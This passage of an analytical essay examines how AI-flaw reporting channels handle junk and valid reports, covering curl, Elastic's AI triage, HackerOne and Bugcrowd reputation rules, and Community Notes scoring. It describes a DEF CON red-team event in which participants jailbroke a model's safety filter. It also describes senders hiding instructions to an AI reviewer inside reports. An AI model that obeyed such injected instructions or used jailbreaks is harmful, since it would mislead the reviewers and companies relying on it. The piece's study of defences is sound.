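Payment alone can't explain the rise in reports at curl. Figures that HackerOne gave to curl show that, in the year before its bounty ended, volume rose sharply there but stayed flat or fell slightly at Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid for reports. Payment may have mattered more at curl because the software is famous and runs on billions of devices, which would make it an obvious target for someone hoping for quick money.

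Some evidence suggests that better tools have not ended junk reports everywhere. Elastic still paid for reports in the first half of 2026 and received more than 1,390, well above its usual total for a full year. The share worth reading fell while curl's was rising. *Copilot or Culprit?* also cites an October news report that Google had halted its open-source bounty programme amid a surge of AI spam. The contrast between Elastic and curl suggests that money still attracts people who don't check their findings, though the two differ in many other ways.

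Figures from the rest of the industry are inconclusive. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a programme for WordPress flaws that pays researchers a mid-six-figure sum each year. The share of reports whose senders said they used AI rose from 16% to about 66% in under five months, but using AI doesn't make a report invalid. Lee reports that HackerOne's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year earlier and that the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but does not give the ratio. HackerOne had also begun closing clear-cut reports automatically and requiring identity checks for paid programmes, so the improvement can't be credited to better reporters alone.

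Valid reports also created a backlog. The number awaiting a fix rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, according to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused its payments in spring 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, linked the pause to the rise in fairly good reports rather than to junk.

Curl's experience is more informative about honest reporters. By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as in almost seven years of paying for reports. Stenberg had worried in 2025 that smaller rewards would put off some highly skilled researchers, and perhaps they did. But AI had made flaws so much easier to find that enough people reported them without pay. An AI incident channel that can't afford rewards may still receive good reports, at least from people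 who enjoy the work or want the credit.

### Ridicule, fees and deposits

When curl ended its bounty, it also promised to keep banning people who submitted AI-generated junk and to ridicule them in public. Ridicule takes the project almost no effort and may deter people who care about their reputation, but it does little to stop someone who sends reports in bulk from disposable accounts. Stenberg believed that an AI model had misled some of the people who sent bad reports, so the ridicule could also fall on beginners who had trusted a tool too much. Good reports later increased, so the threat didn't silence skilled researchers as a group, but we can't tell from that increase whether beginners saw others mocked and kept quiet.

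Curl also publishes reports after it closes them, including most of the invalid ones. This exposes people's mistakes too, but senders can use a pseudonym, and publication lets outsiders check the maintainers' decisions.

People often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg refused because international payments are complicated, refunds and disputes would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Cantina, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software, takes a deposit instead. It keeps the deposit if a report is spam or careless AI output, but returns it if staff reject a report made in good faith.

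A deposit has a large advantage over suspending accounts because its cost grows with the number of reports. The sender of 400 machine-written reports stood to make $1,560 before paying for a new account. With a $4 deposit on each report, the sender would lose $1,568 on the 392 bad ones, more than the scheme would earn. An honest user with a 10% risk of wrongful rejection would lose 40 cents on average, far below the $10 margin in the earlier example.

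A deposit requires someone to decide which rejected reports were made in good faith, and the records of closed reports rarely show that. It also requires a means of payment, which excludes some people and makes anonymity harder. It suits professional researchers who expect a reward better than it suits someone who has been harmed and wants to warn others.

### When barriers cost more than they save

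In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) modelled how barriers to reporting, such as a deposit, a cap or a compulsory demonstration, affect the company they are supposed to protect. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The barriers burden researchers but not attackers, who never file reports. Some researchers leave, and the company then has fewer reports to read but suffers more attacks.

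In the main example, a tougher rule reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The company's total costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 units if reading reports is free, but fall from 16.8 to 15.7 if reading them is expensive (0.4 on the model's scale). The rule breaks even at a reading cost of about 0.21. That threshold rises with the damage a successful attack would do, so the companies that would suffer the most damage are the least likely to benefit from the rule.

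When fewer researchers take part, each one's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The company may not notice that the group as a whole finds less, because average results per researcher improve.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out junk reports, which are the main reason for having the rules. It also assumes that the company keeps its rewards fixed. In the main example, a company that can adjust its rewards freely never gains from the barrier, because it can discourage reports more cheaply by paying less.

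Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that needs fewer assumptions. A rule has certainly helped the company if the savings exceed the cost of one successful attack multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. Suppose a rule saves $60,000 a year but loses two such reports. If an attack would cost $25,000, the rule saves the company money even if attackers find both flaws. If an attack would cost $1 million, the company can't tell whether the rule helped without knowing how often attackers find what researchers miss. The test omits customers' losses, which for an AI product may be larger than the company's.

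### What changes when the product is an AI model

Failing to reproduce a reported problem is much weaker evidence against a report about an AI model than against one about ordinary software. An ordinary software flaw usually appears every time somebody follows the same steps, but an AI model may give a dangerous answer once and a safe one the next time. If a failure occurs in one run out of 20, staff who try the prompt five times have a 77% chance of missing it. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

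Staff may also be testing the wrong product. Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the remaining details to a free-text box.

Some harms can't be detected from a single case. A refused loan, for example, is consistent with both a fair model and a biased one. To tell which, the applicant would need to compare many similar applications. Only the lender holds these, although a channel could pool reports from several applicants. Some victims also can't repeat what happened to them, or shouldn't have to. Nobody should ask a person in crisis to restart a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

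A developer can take over much of this work. With the user's permission, it can retrieve the conversation from its logs, identify the model version, and run the prompt and close variations many times. An independent database has no access to those logs, so it should not apply the same standard of proof.

### The DEF CON trial

The closest thing to a test of bug bounty methods on AI flaws was a two-day event at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, the filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

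The participants had to show that the system's behaviour contradicted a claim in its public documentation. A panel from the model's safety programme judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the documentation. Independent experts were available to mediate disputes, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*.

The panel checked the simplest points first and studied only the reports that passed. It sent most back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure. If the documentation says that a filter misses 2% of harmful prompts, and that figure is correct, someone who tries 50 prompts still has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the filter. One success therefore doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Six successes out of 50 would be strong evidence that the filter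 misses more than 2%, because at that rate six or more would occur only about once in 2,000 such tests.

This argument fails if the sender tried 5,000 prompts and reported the 50 that worked best. The organisers prevented such selective reporting by recording every prompt and answer. Spot checks of these records caught several participants whose arguments did not match their data.

Many participants found the standard hard to meet. After half a day, the judges raised the main reward tenfold to $500 and added a $50 reward for a single good example, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. One security engineer had been frustrated when the panel rejected individual examples, but the small rewards kept him going. He eventually produced systematic evidence and won $2,350 in total.

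The $50 reward also attracted many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Participants could produce these quickly, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for single examples. This is a small piece of evidence that paying for easy, unproven examples attracts many of them. It avoids one problem with the curl case, because the examples arrived within hours, too quickly for changes in AI tools to explain the volume.

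Personal help from organisers and volunteers made the evidence rule workable. In an account on the AI Village website, a first-time reporter described the process as daunting but received advice to add quantitative evidence. Another participant asked the panel whether reporting required statistical knowledge, then added nine prompts and a failure rate. By the end of the day he had submitted six reports and received rewards for four (AI Village). People using a public web form wouldn't have this help, so the same rule would probably turn more of them away.

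The participants were also unusually similar. McGregor and colleagues think this helped the panel judge every report, and they warn that a product with a wider range of users would attract reports that require specialised knowledge of law, medicine or particular cultures. They suggest that a company should forbid uses of its model for which it can't assess flaw reports. That would be drastic for speakers of small languages, who could lose the product altogether.

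One successful report needed hardly any statistics. A policy researcher showed that OLMo, whose documentation seemed to allow its use for legal advice, readily gave such advice and that some of it was false. The panel changed the documentation to exclude that use. A single clear example can be enough to show that a model contradicts what a company has promised, but not to show how often the model fails.

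### Triage by AI

AI makes reports easier to write, and companies now use it to review them as well. Lee reports that HackerOne's software agents process nearly half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and other invalid submissions. By HackerOne's own measurements, the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions.

Elastic built a second system for the reports that pass HackerOne's first screening. An AI model analyses each report in eight stages, then a separate review assesses it independently before taking the first analysis into account. If their conclusions differ fundamentally, the report goes straight to a security engineer. Otherwise the system may try to reproduce the flaw on an isolated computer that shuts down after 30 minutes. A person still makes the final decision. Processing a typical report costs about $2, whereas a senior engineer would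 need 30 to 60 minutes.

Elastic's system matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. At a programme like curl's, where about 15% of reports prove to be vulnerabilities, software that rejected every report would also match staff decisions about 85% of the time. Elastic's system does recommend accepting some reports, and in tests on a smaller sample, staff had accepted 68% of those. But the agreement rate does not show what share of valid reports the software would reject, which is the figure that matters most for honest reporters.

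Unusual reports are most at risk of being wrongly rejected. Elastic's system requires stronger evidence for types of report that staff have rarely accepted, which is sensible on average. Suppose a report's evidence is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If staff have accepted half of all reports of that type, this one has a 91% chance of being valid. If they have accepted 2%, the chance is only 17%. But the 2% may be low because earlier staff didn't understand the reports, in which case the software would repeat their mistake. Elastic plans to feed new human decisions back into the system, which could entrench such a bias if reviewers defer to the software.

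Small tests can hide a triage system's errors on particular types of report. Elastic's rules looked effective on a sample of 300 reports, but a run on more than 3,300 showed that the system was too strict with reports of cross-site scripting, a common type of web flaw. If a type of harm appeared only three times in the whole archive, testing on those reports would reveal almost nothing about the software's errors on that type.

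AI reviewers are also sensitive to how a sender tells the story, which favours confident writers over hesitant ones. Early versions of Elastic's system adopted the report's wording without checking it in over 30% of analyses. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), based on 4,281 bug bounty reports, found that a report's narrative leads language models to misjudge severity.

A dishonest sender can also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the report. Elastic limits the damage by preventing its AI reviewer from contacting anyone or approving payments. Filtering is harder for channels that accept reports of AI flaws, because an honest report about hidden instructions may have to include them as evidence. Software that rejects every report containing such instructions would therefore reject some honest reports.

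### Where triage gives a distinctive result

The *mass sender* is the easiest to stop. If the channel accepts only reports with a working demonstration, the sender's software has to test all 400 claims before submitting any. Eight would pass, and staff would spend under 3 hours reading them instead of 133 hours reading all 400.

A strict programme applying the same rule would close the *engineer's* report as incomplete, because no outsider can reproduce the test. A reward would not help, since payment creates another record of who the engineer is. Staff should instead send the report to someone with the authority to request the log from the company.

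Staff can reproduce the error reported by the woman whose health chatbot misread an idiom, since they can type the phrase and get the same advice. But her report fails at the next step, assessing severity, if they rely on translation software. An appeal to a human reviewer would also fail if the reviewer used the same translation.

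## Reputation penalties for invalid reports

Besides triaging individual reports, some channels keep a record of each sender and restrict people whose earlier reports staff judged invalid. Without such a *reputation penalty*, a careless report has almost no consequences for its sender, while the recipient may spend half an hour or more on it. The threat of losing access gives people a reason to check their claims first, but when staff wrongly judge an honest person's report invalid, that person risks losing access as well as having the report rejected.

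### How HackerOne keeps score

Every account on HackerOne starts with 100 reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, the account then gains or loses points depending on how the recipient labels each report it sends. The meanings in this table come from HackerOne's *Report States*.

| Label | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged or Resolved | The recipient has confirmed the flaw or fixed it | +7 |
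| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action, often because it is out of scope or the company accepts the risk | 0 |
| Not Applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible problem and shows no effect on security | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no real vulnerability, or is incomprehensible, abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

The points for a duplicate report depend on the outcome of the original. A second person who reports a confirmed flaw before it becomes public can get 2 points, but one who repeats a report marked Not Applicable loses 5. If staff wrongly rejected the first report that a health chatbot misreads an idiom in a user's language, the next speaker of that language to report it could lose points too.

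Each reward adds 10 to 50 points, so a person can build a high total by reporting often, even if many of those reports fail. HackerOne therefore calculates *Signal*, the average number of points per report, which ranges from −10 to 7. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, two people have 141 points each, but one has a Signal of 4.6 and the other 2.09. Signal excludes duplicates, Informative reports and reports that senders close themselves. HackerOne calculates it only for people with more than three closed reports.

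Companies can require a minimum Signal, based on the sender's previous 365 days. If *v* is the share of a person's reports that are valid, and staff mark all the others Not Applicable, then

Signal = 7*v* − 5(1 − *v*) = 12*v* − 5

This gives the success rate that each threshold demands. The descriptions come from HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*.

| Minimum Signal | Valid reports needed | HackerOne's description |
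|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | Excludes only people with a consistently negative recent record |
| 0.0 | 42% | The usual default |
| 1.0 | 50% | For people with a demonstrable record of success |
| 3.0 | 67% | Above this level, only a minority of active researchers qualify |
| 7.0 | 100% | The maximum |

Even the lowest threshold requires one valid report in three, which is high by the standards of some bounty programmes. Curl confirmed little more than 15% of its reports in its better years. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), most reports to Google's reward programmes lead to no bug in a product. If Google used HackerOne's points and marked all of those reports Not Applicable, its reports would average less than 1.0, though some of them may be duplicates.

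### Three trial reports

People below a company's threshold can usually still file a trial report. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* explains that each person has three trial reports to use across all companies. Any confirmed report restores all three, and a duplicate of somebody else's valid, unpublished report restores one. Otherwise, filing the third starts a 90-day pause, during which the sender can't report to companies whose threshold they don't meet but can still report to vulnerability disclosure programmes and companies without a threshold.

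A sender who is right 15% of the time has a 61% chance of failing with all three trial reports. Senders don't get a trial report back when a report is labeled Informative or when they withdraw a mistaken one.

The 90-day pause, which replaced a 30-day timer, starts when the sender files the third report, whether or not anyone has read it. HackerOne defends the pause by saying that people who find real flaws never have to wait, but that is true only if companies confirm reports quickly. Suppose a newcomer finds a flaw that affects twelve AI companies, and doesn't meet the threshold at any of them. The newcomer could warn three companies, but would then have to wait for one to confirm the flaw before warning the rest.

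### Who chooses the label

If a person files 40 reports in a year and six are valid, their success rate is 15%, but their Signal depends mainly on how recipients label the other 34.

| Labels on the 34 failed reports | Signal | Meets 0.0 | Meets 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Spam | −7.45 | No | No |
| All Not Applicable | −3.2 | No | No |
| 9 Not Applicable, 25 Informative | −0.2 | No | No |
| 7 Not Applicable, 27 Informative | 0.54 | Yes | No |
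| 6 Not Applicable, 28 Informative | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| All Informative | 7.0 | Yes | Yes |

The score in the last row is perfect because HackerOne leaves Informative reports out of the average, so only the six valid reports count. If HackerOne counted Informative reports as zeros, the person's Signal would be 1.05, which would still meet a threshold of 1.0.

The recipient can often justify either of two labels. Suppose an AI company's security programme receives a report that its model gives dangerous medical advice. Staff could mark it Informative because the programme doesn't cover medical advice, or Not Applicable because the report shows no effect on security. In the example above, changing one label from Informative to Not Applicable can take the sender below a threshold of 1.0. HackerOne's analysts check reports first if the company buys that service, but the company can still change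 the result.

This discretion matters most when the recipient is the company the report accuses. That company could restrict a critic by consistently choosing the harsher label, and each decision would look reasonable on its own. A sender's Signal applies across the platform, so one company's labels can also make it harder for that person to report flaws to another.

According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, a sender who disagrees can ask HackerOne to mediate only within three months of the report's closure and only if their Signal is above 0. The person with nine Not Applicable labels has a Signal of −0.2, so they can't challenge any of the labels, even if two are wrong and correcting those two would raise their Signal to 0.54 and let them request mediation again.

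The mediators' power is also limited. According to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, they can send the company a recommendation or, if the company uses the service of HackerOne's analysts, have the analysts change the report. If a company has disabled disclosure, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* forbid senders by default from publishing their reports, even those the company has marked Not Applicable. A person could therefore lose points for a true report and not be allowed to show it to anyone who might confirm it.

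### Whether a good record earns a better verdict

Penalties do more harm if reviewers also give people with weak records less benefit of the doubt. *From Reviewers' Lens* tested for this with software that found 259 pairs of HackerOne reports that described much the same flaw but received different labels. The sender with the higher reputation got the better label in 60% of the pairs, and the sender with the lower reputation got it in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal scores.

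Reviewers may have favoured familiar names, but the pattern has other possible explanations. The researchers took reputation scores from public profiles, and those scores probably included points earned from the reports being compared. Reports with similar text can also describe different risks. In one pair, both senders showed that an attacker could hide a website inside another page and trick visitors into clicking on it. The sender with 8,342 points had tested an online application, and the company fixed it. The sender with 44 points had tested the website of Kubernetes, a software project, and reviewers answered that the attack couldn't change anything sensitive there. That would be a good reason to treat the reports differently, whoever sent them.

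A second test covered reports that software had classified as invalid. Human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from senders with high reputations and 31% of those from senders with low ones. But people with good records probably do send more valid reports, including some that software wrongly rejects, and the software classified reports without their videos or other attachments. A better test would hide the senders' names from half of the reviewers. Until somebody runs one, it is reasonable to suspect bias, and hiding names during the first review would be a simple precaution.

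### Node.js and Bugcrowd tighten their rules

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, received more than 30 vulnerability reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. Its security team could not keep up with the poor ones and began to require a HackerOne Signal of 1.0, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). If each report took between half an hour and three hours, as at curl, 30 reports would take a small team with other work between 15 and 90 hours.

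At first, newcomers with no Signal could still file reports. On 19 February the project ended this and told new researchers to contact its security staff through the OpenJS Foundation's Slack, a chat service, which people whose Signal is too low can also use. Someone with a serious discovery can therefore still reach a person, and a short conversation may show whether a full report is worthwhile. This suits programmers who already use Slack, but a member of the public would have to join an unfamiliar workspace, work out whom to message and explain a confidential problem to a stranger.

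Bugcrowd introduced its own penalties in March 2026, in response to its surge of low-quality reports. Bugcrowd found that some accounts belonged to security firms that were using its staff to train AI systems. The firms sent thin reports from many accounts and used the verdicts to teach their software which findings were valid. The new rules were as follows:

- Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that mass-produce submissions in this way. To return, the owner must appeal and prove their identity.
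- Ten consecutive invalid reports trigger a review. Bugcrowd may then suspend the account for 30 days if the reports came from automated or AI tools and the sender hadn't checked them properly.
- Anyone with ten invalid reports must prove their identity before filing more.

The second rule is more careful than HackerOne's formula because it takes into account how the failures came about, but its trigger still affects many honest people. Someone who is right 15% of the time has a 20% chance of failing with all of their first ten reports. Their chance of at least one run of ten failures is 49% within 20 reports and 69% within 30. Someone who is right half the time has only a 0.1% chance of failing with all of their first ten. Someone who sends 400 machine-written reports with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance of triggering a review with the first ten and is almost certain to trigger one eventually.

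Bugcrowd has described this rule in different ways. A later post mentions "30-day suspensions after 10 consecutive invalid reports", without the condition about unchecked automation. Bugcrowd's summary of its May update lists bans for accounts with ten or more invalid reports. An honest beginner who reads only that summary will expect a ban after ten mistakes, so the loose wording could deter some people the original rule would not have penalized.

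The May update also limited how many reports an account with a poor record can have open at once. When staff finish with one, the sender can file another. This limit harms a careful person much less than a suspension would, because it only delays their next report.

### Why platforms penalise failed reports

When HackerOne introduced Signal thresholds in 2016, staff were marking 28% of reports Not Applicable or Spam, and 10% of the people on the platform sent half of these. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* presents this concentration as a reason for the thresholds. Out of every 1,000 reports, restricting that 10% could remove up to 140 of the 280 bad ones without affecting anyone else. The other 140 come from the remaining 90% of people, most of whom send few bad reports, so a threshold strict enough to stop those reports would affect many more people.

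*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) reports that thresholds and limits on the number of reports together cut invalid reports on HackerOne from 54% to about 25%. But HackerOne's announcement attributes a halving of bad reports to earlier measures and puts the level at 28% when thresholds began, so most of the improvement can't be due to the thresholds.

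Laszka and colleagues model why people send reports they haven't checked. In their model, a researcher earns money for valid reports and loses nothing for invalid ones, so they profit most by not checking. Suppose the researcher has 100 suspicions, of which 20 are correct. With no penalty, they send all 100. If the channel accepts reports only from people who are right at least 74% of the time, they can send at most seven wrong ones alongside the 20 correct ones. To find and discard the other 73 wrong ones, they would have to check about 91 suspicions.

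The model compares three rules by the organisation's net benefit, which is the value of valid reports minus rewards and the cost of reading every report. The first rule requires a minimum success rate, the second caps the number of reports, and the third raises rewards but deducts money for each invalid report. When all researchers were equally good at checking, the best settings improved the benefit by 70% for the minimum success rate, 55% for the cap and 69% for deductions. When some researchers were slower at checking, the gains fell to 31%, 13% and 52%. Deductions did best in this mixed group because each researcher could decide how much checking was worthwhile, whereas the minimum success rate required the same accuracy from everyone.

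These figures come from invented inputs, so they are better evidence of how the rules rank than of the size of any gain. Laszka and colleagues also warn that strict rules reduce the number of valid reports, and that all three rules can drive researchers away if rewards are low. The model assumes that researchers care only about money and time, so we can learn little from it about channels that pay nothing. It also assumes that everyone can check their suspicions if they spend long enough. A person who can't check at all, and whose suspicions are right 20% of the time, can't meet any threshold above 20%, however honest they are.

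### Cheap pseudonyms and distrust of newcomers

A penalty has little force if the sender can open a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem with a game in which strangers meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn one point each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns two points, and the victim loses one. Everybody can see the record attached to each name.

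When names are permanent, players cooperate because a cheat can expect bad treatment in the next round. A cheat who can change names freely can avoid that treatment by returning as a newcomer. Established players can prevent this by exploiting newcomers for a while, so that a cheat loses more by taking a new name than they gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". They proved that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. Letting people change names freely therefore means accepting some unfair treatment of honest newcomers.

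The loss grows with turnover. If a tenth of the players are replaced by newcomers each round, the group loses about 5% of the benefit of full cooperation. If a fifth are replaced, it loses 11%. The proof covers only groups in which fewer than 30% leave each round. Most people may report to a public AI incident channel only once, so most honest reporters would get the worse treatment given to newcomers and never the better treatment that is supposed to follow.

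Unlike the newcomers in the model, real newcomers can choose to leave. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After a girl deceived the group for months, its members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were real parents. Many people stopped posting, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

Merely requiring an account can have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis that suddenly stopped accepting edits from people who hadn't logged in. They estimated that on a typical wiki, edits that others later reversed fell by 77%, from 44 to 10 a week, while edits that others left in place fell by 34%, from 617 to 409. The wikis lost about six acceptable edits for every bad one they avoided, even though accounts were free and could be pseudonymous. People who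 already had accounts also contributed less, perhaps because they had fewer visitors' edits to respond to.

Each wiki's administrators chose when to make the change, and the study did not compare these wikis with similar ones that kept open editing. If administrators acted during unusual bursts of vandalism, some of the fall in bad edits might have happened anyway. Fixing a bad edit also takes far less work than investigating a false report, and most edits to these wikis were good, whereas most reports to a busy channel may be bad.

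If the same percentages applied to the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 50 of them legitimate, requiring accounts would leave 33 legitimate reports and about 219 others. At 20 minutes per report, staff would save about 250 hours but lose 17 legitimate reports, or about 15 hours saved for each legitimate report lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the lost reports were.

Raising the cost of a new account makes penalties harder to escape. If a channel allowed each new account three reports, the mass sender would need about 130 accounts to submit the whole batch. At $50 per account, this would cost $6,500, far more than the $1,560 the batch could earn. At $5 per account, it would cost $650, and the scheme would still be profitable. Bugcrowd saw people rotate accounts this way and gave it as a reason for checking identities.

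But a fee high enough to stop rich people from cheating may exclude honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times less to some players than to others. The fee needed to deter the richer players from cheating would keep the poorer ones out altogether.

### When the sender reports only once

The case for reputation penalties depends on people using the channel again, keeping the same identity, receiving fair verdicts and finding new accounts hard to get. These assumptions fit the hostile rival fairly well. A professional who regularly reports flaws has a record to protect but can demonstrate this flaw, so a threshold of 1.0 would probably not deter them from reporting it.

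Reputation penalties suit the engineer badly. This is the engineer's only report, so the threat of losing future access gives no extra reason to be accurate. For the same reason, the threat is useless against a liar who plans to file only once. The engineer also has no record, so a channel with Node.js's rules would require them to message a staff member first. Building a record beforehand would take months and link several reports to one name, which might help the employer identify the engineer.

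Reputation penalties assume that reports are judged fairly, and that assumption is weak for the woman who reports the misread idiom. Staff who rely on translation software could mark her report Not Applicable in good faith. If other speakers of her language then reported the same failure, their reports would count as duplicates of an invalid one. A system that treats past verdicts as evidence of a sender's reliability would give all of them bad records because the staff didn't understand their language.

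The man who thought a chatbot had stolen his address would lose 5 points. He has too few reports for HackerOne to calculate a Signal, so the loss would do him little practical harm unless he reported often. But he might not know that, and seeing his score fall after he tried to help might deter him from reporting the next problem.

### Milder rules

A channel could give honest mistakes a neutral label. HackerOne already does this in part. If staff ask for more information and the sender doesn't reply for 30 days, the system closes the report as Informative, and the sender loses no points. Extending this to every report that staff can't verify would protect honest senders, as long as those reports didn't count against the few trial reports a sender is allowed.

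In Friedman and Resnick's model, players must punish accidental cheating as well as deliberate cheating, because otherwise every cheat would claim it was an accident. A careless sender can likewise always claim an honest mistake, but staff at a reporting channel know more than the players do. They can see whether a person has filed one mistaken report or 392, and can ask what the sender did to test each claim. Bugcrowd's review before suspension shows that a platform can distinguish carelessness from honest mistakes, though it takes staff time.

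Appeals would correct some wrong labels, but only if the people with the lowest scores could use them. A channel could give everyone one appeal, restore it whenever the sender wins, and assign the case to somebody who didn't make the first decision. If a report accuses the company that receives it, the reviewer should come from outside that company. GitLab, a software company, has its support staff send disputes back to HackerOne instead of reviewing them again, according to GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*. This avoids conflicting answers, but a sender whose Signal is too low for mediation then has nowhere else to take the dispute.

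Another approach is to reward good records without punishing bad ones. Staff could read reports from proven senders first, as Bugcrowd recommends, or give those senders public credit. Reading their reports first would let newcomers keep their access, but newcomers might wait indefinitely if the queue never emptied. Staff could prevent that by reserving part of each day for people without a record. If staff can read 24 reports a day and reserve six of those for newcomers, a backlog of 60 newcomer reports would take ten days to clear, however many reports proven senders filed. Urgent reports, such as those about a risk to life, would need to bypass both queues.

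The mildest rule penalises only proven fabrication, such as a forged log. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, penalising every rejection meant 820 penalties, 420 of them on people who had acted in good faith. If staff could prove that 20 of the 50 liars had forged evidence, penalising only those 20 would spare all 420 good-faith reporters, but also the other 30 liars and the 350 people who sent claims without checking them.

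A limit on open reports can control most of that carelessness without requiring staff to judge anyone's honesty. If each account could have three reports open at a time, and staff took a day to close them, the mass sender would need more than four months to submit all 400. The engineer, the woman, the mistaken man and the rival have one report each, so they would never reach the limit.

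## Bridging-based rating and minority concerns

A channel could ask other people to judge each report instead of relying on the sender's record. A simple vote would favour whichever side brought more voters. *Bridging-based rating* scores items higher when people who usually disagree with one another approve of them. X, formerly Twitter, uses it in Community Notes, where volunteers write short corrections ("notes") to misleading posts and rate each other's work. The public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

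In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) treat bridging as a way to allocate attention. Most social media feeds promote whatever attracts clicks and comments, which can reward divisiveness. A bridging feed would instead promote posts that opposing groups both like. The aim is to increase understanding and trust across social divides without making everyone agree.

An incident channel also has to allocate scarce attention, but its purpose is to find reports that are true and serious. People who disagree about politics can still agree on something false. For example, people on both the left and right might approve the report from the man who thought a chatbot had stolen his address, because most people object to data theft and few know how a chatbot's memory feature works.

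### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters mark a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the algorithm under the programme's original name. It predicts each rating with a formula:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n*.
- μ is the global mean, the general tendency of raters to mark notes Helpful.
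- iᵤ is the rater term, which is high for lenient raters and low for harsh ones.
- iₙ is the note term, the helpfulness that remains after allowing for the raters' leniency and viewpoints.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a line with zero in the middle.
- fₙ is the note's viewpoint, a position on the same line.

The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoint scores is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The formula already accounts for a left-leaning rater's approval of a left-leaning note this way, so that approval adds little to the note term, which decides publication.

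Nobody tells the algorithm anyone's politics. It works out all of these values from the ratings alone, by looking for the set that minimises

Σ(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

where rᵤₙ is the actual rating. The first part measures prediction error, and the rest is a penalty on large values. Because the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. A missing rating does not count as a rejection.

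In the 2022 version, a note was Helpful if its note term was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between were labelled "Needs More Ratings" and stayed hidden from the public. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with a Not Helpful cut-off of −0.05. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a basic rule that keeps the Helpful threshold at 0.40 but also requires a note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X now combines several such models, including separate ones for topics and groups of users, so these numbers are only the core of the current rule.

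### Fourteen approvals can beat eighteen

Suppose the global mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and every rater belongs to one of two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Three notes receive these ratings:

| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals from the +1 camp | 7 of 10 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Approvals from the −1 camp | 7 of 10 | 0 of 2 | Nobody rated it |
| Total approvals | 14 | 18 | 18 |
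| Note term | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Note viewpoint | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Result | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |

We can nearly reproduce the figures for Note B by ignoring the small penalties. The +1 camp's average rating is 1, so 1 = 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ. The −1 camp's average is 0, so 0 = 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ. Adding the equations gives iₙ = 0.3, so fₙ = 0.5. For Note A, both camps average 0.7, so iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. In this example, the note term iₙ is roughly the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the global mean, so two people from one camp can count for as much as 18 from the other.

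Nobody in the −1 camp has rated Note C, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. The penalties resolve this by assigning five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint, so the note scores lower than it would if two opponents had rejected it. This is a sensible precaution against one-sided voting, but it could unfairly lower the score of a report that only one group understands.

### Whether the method works

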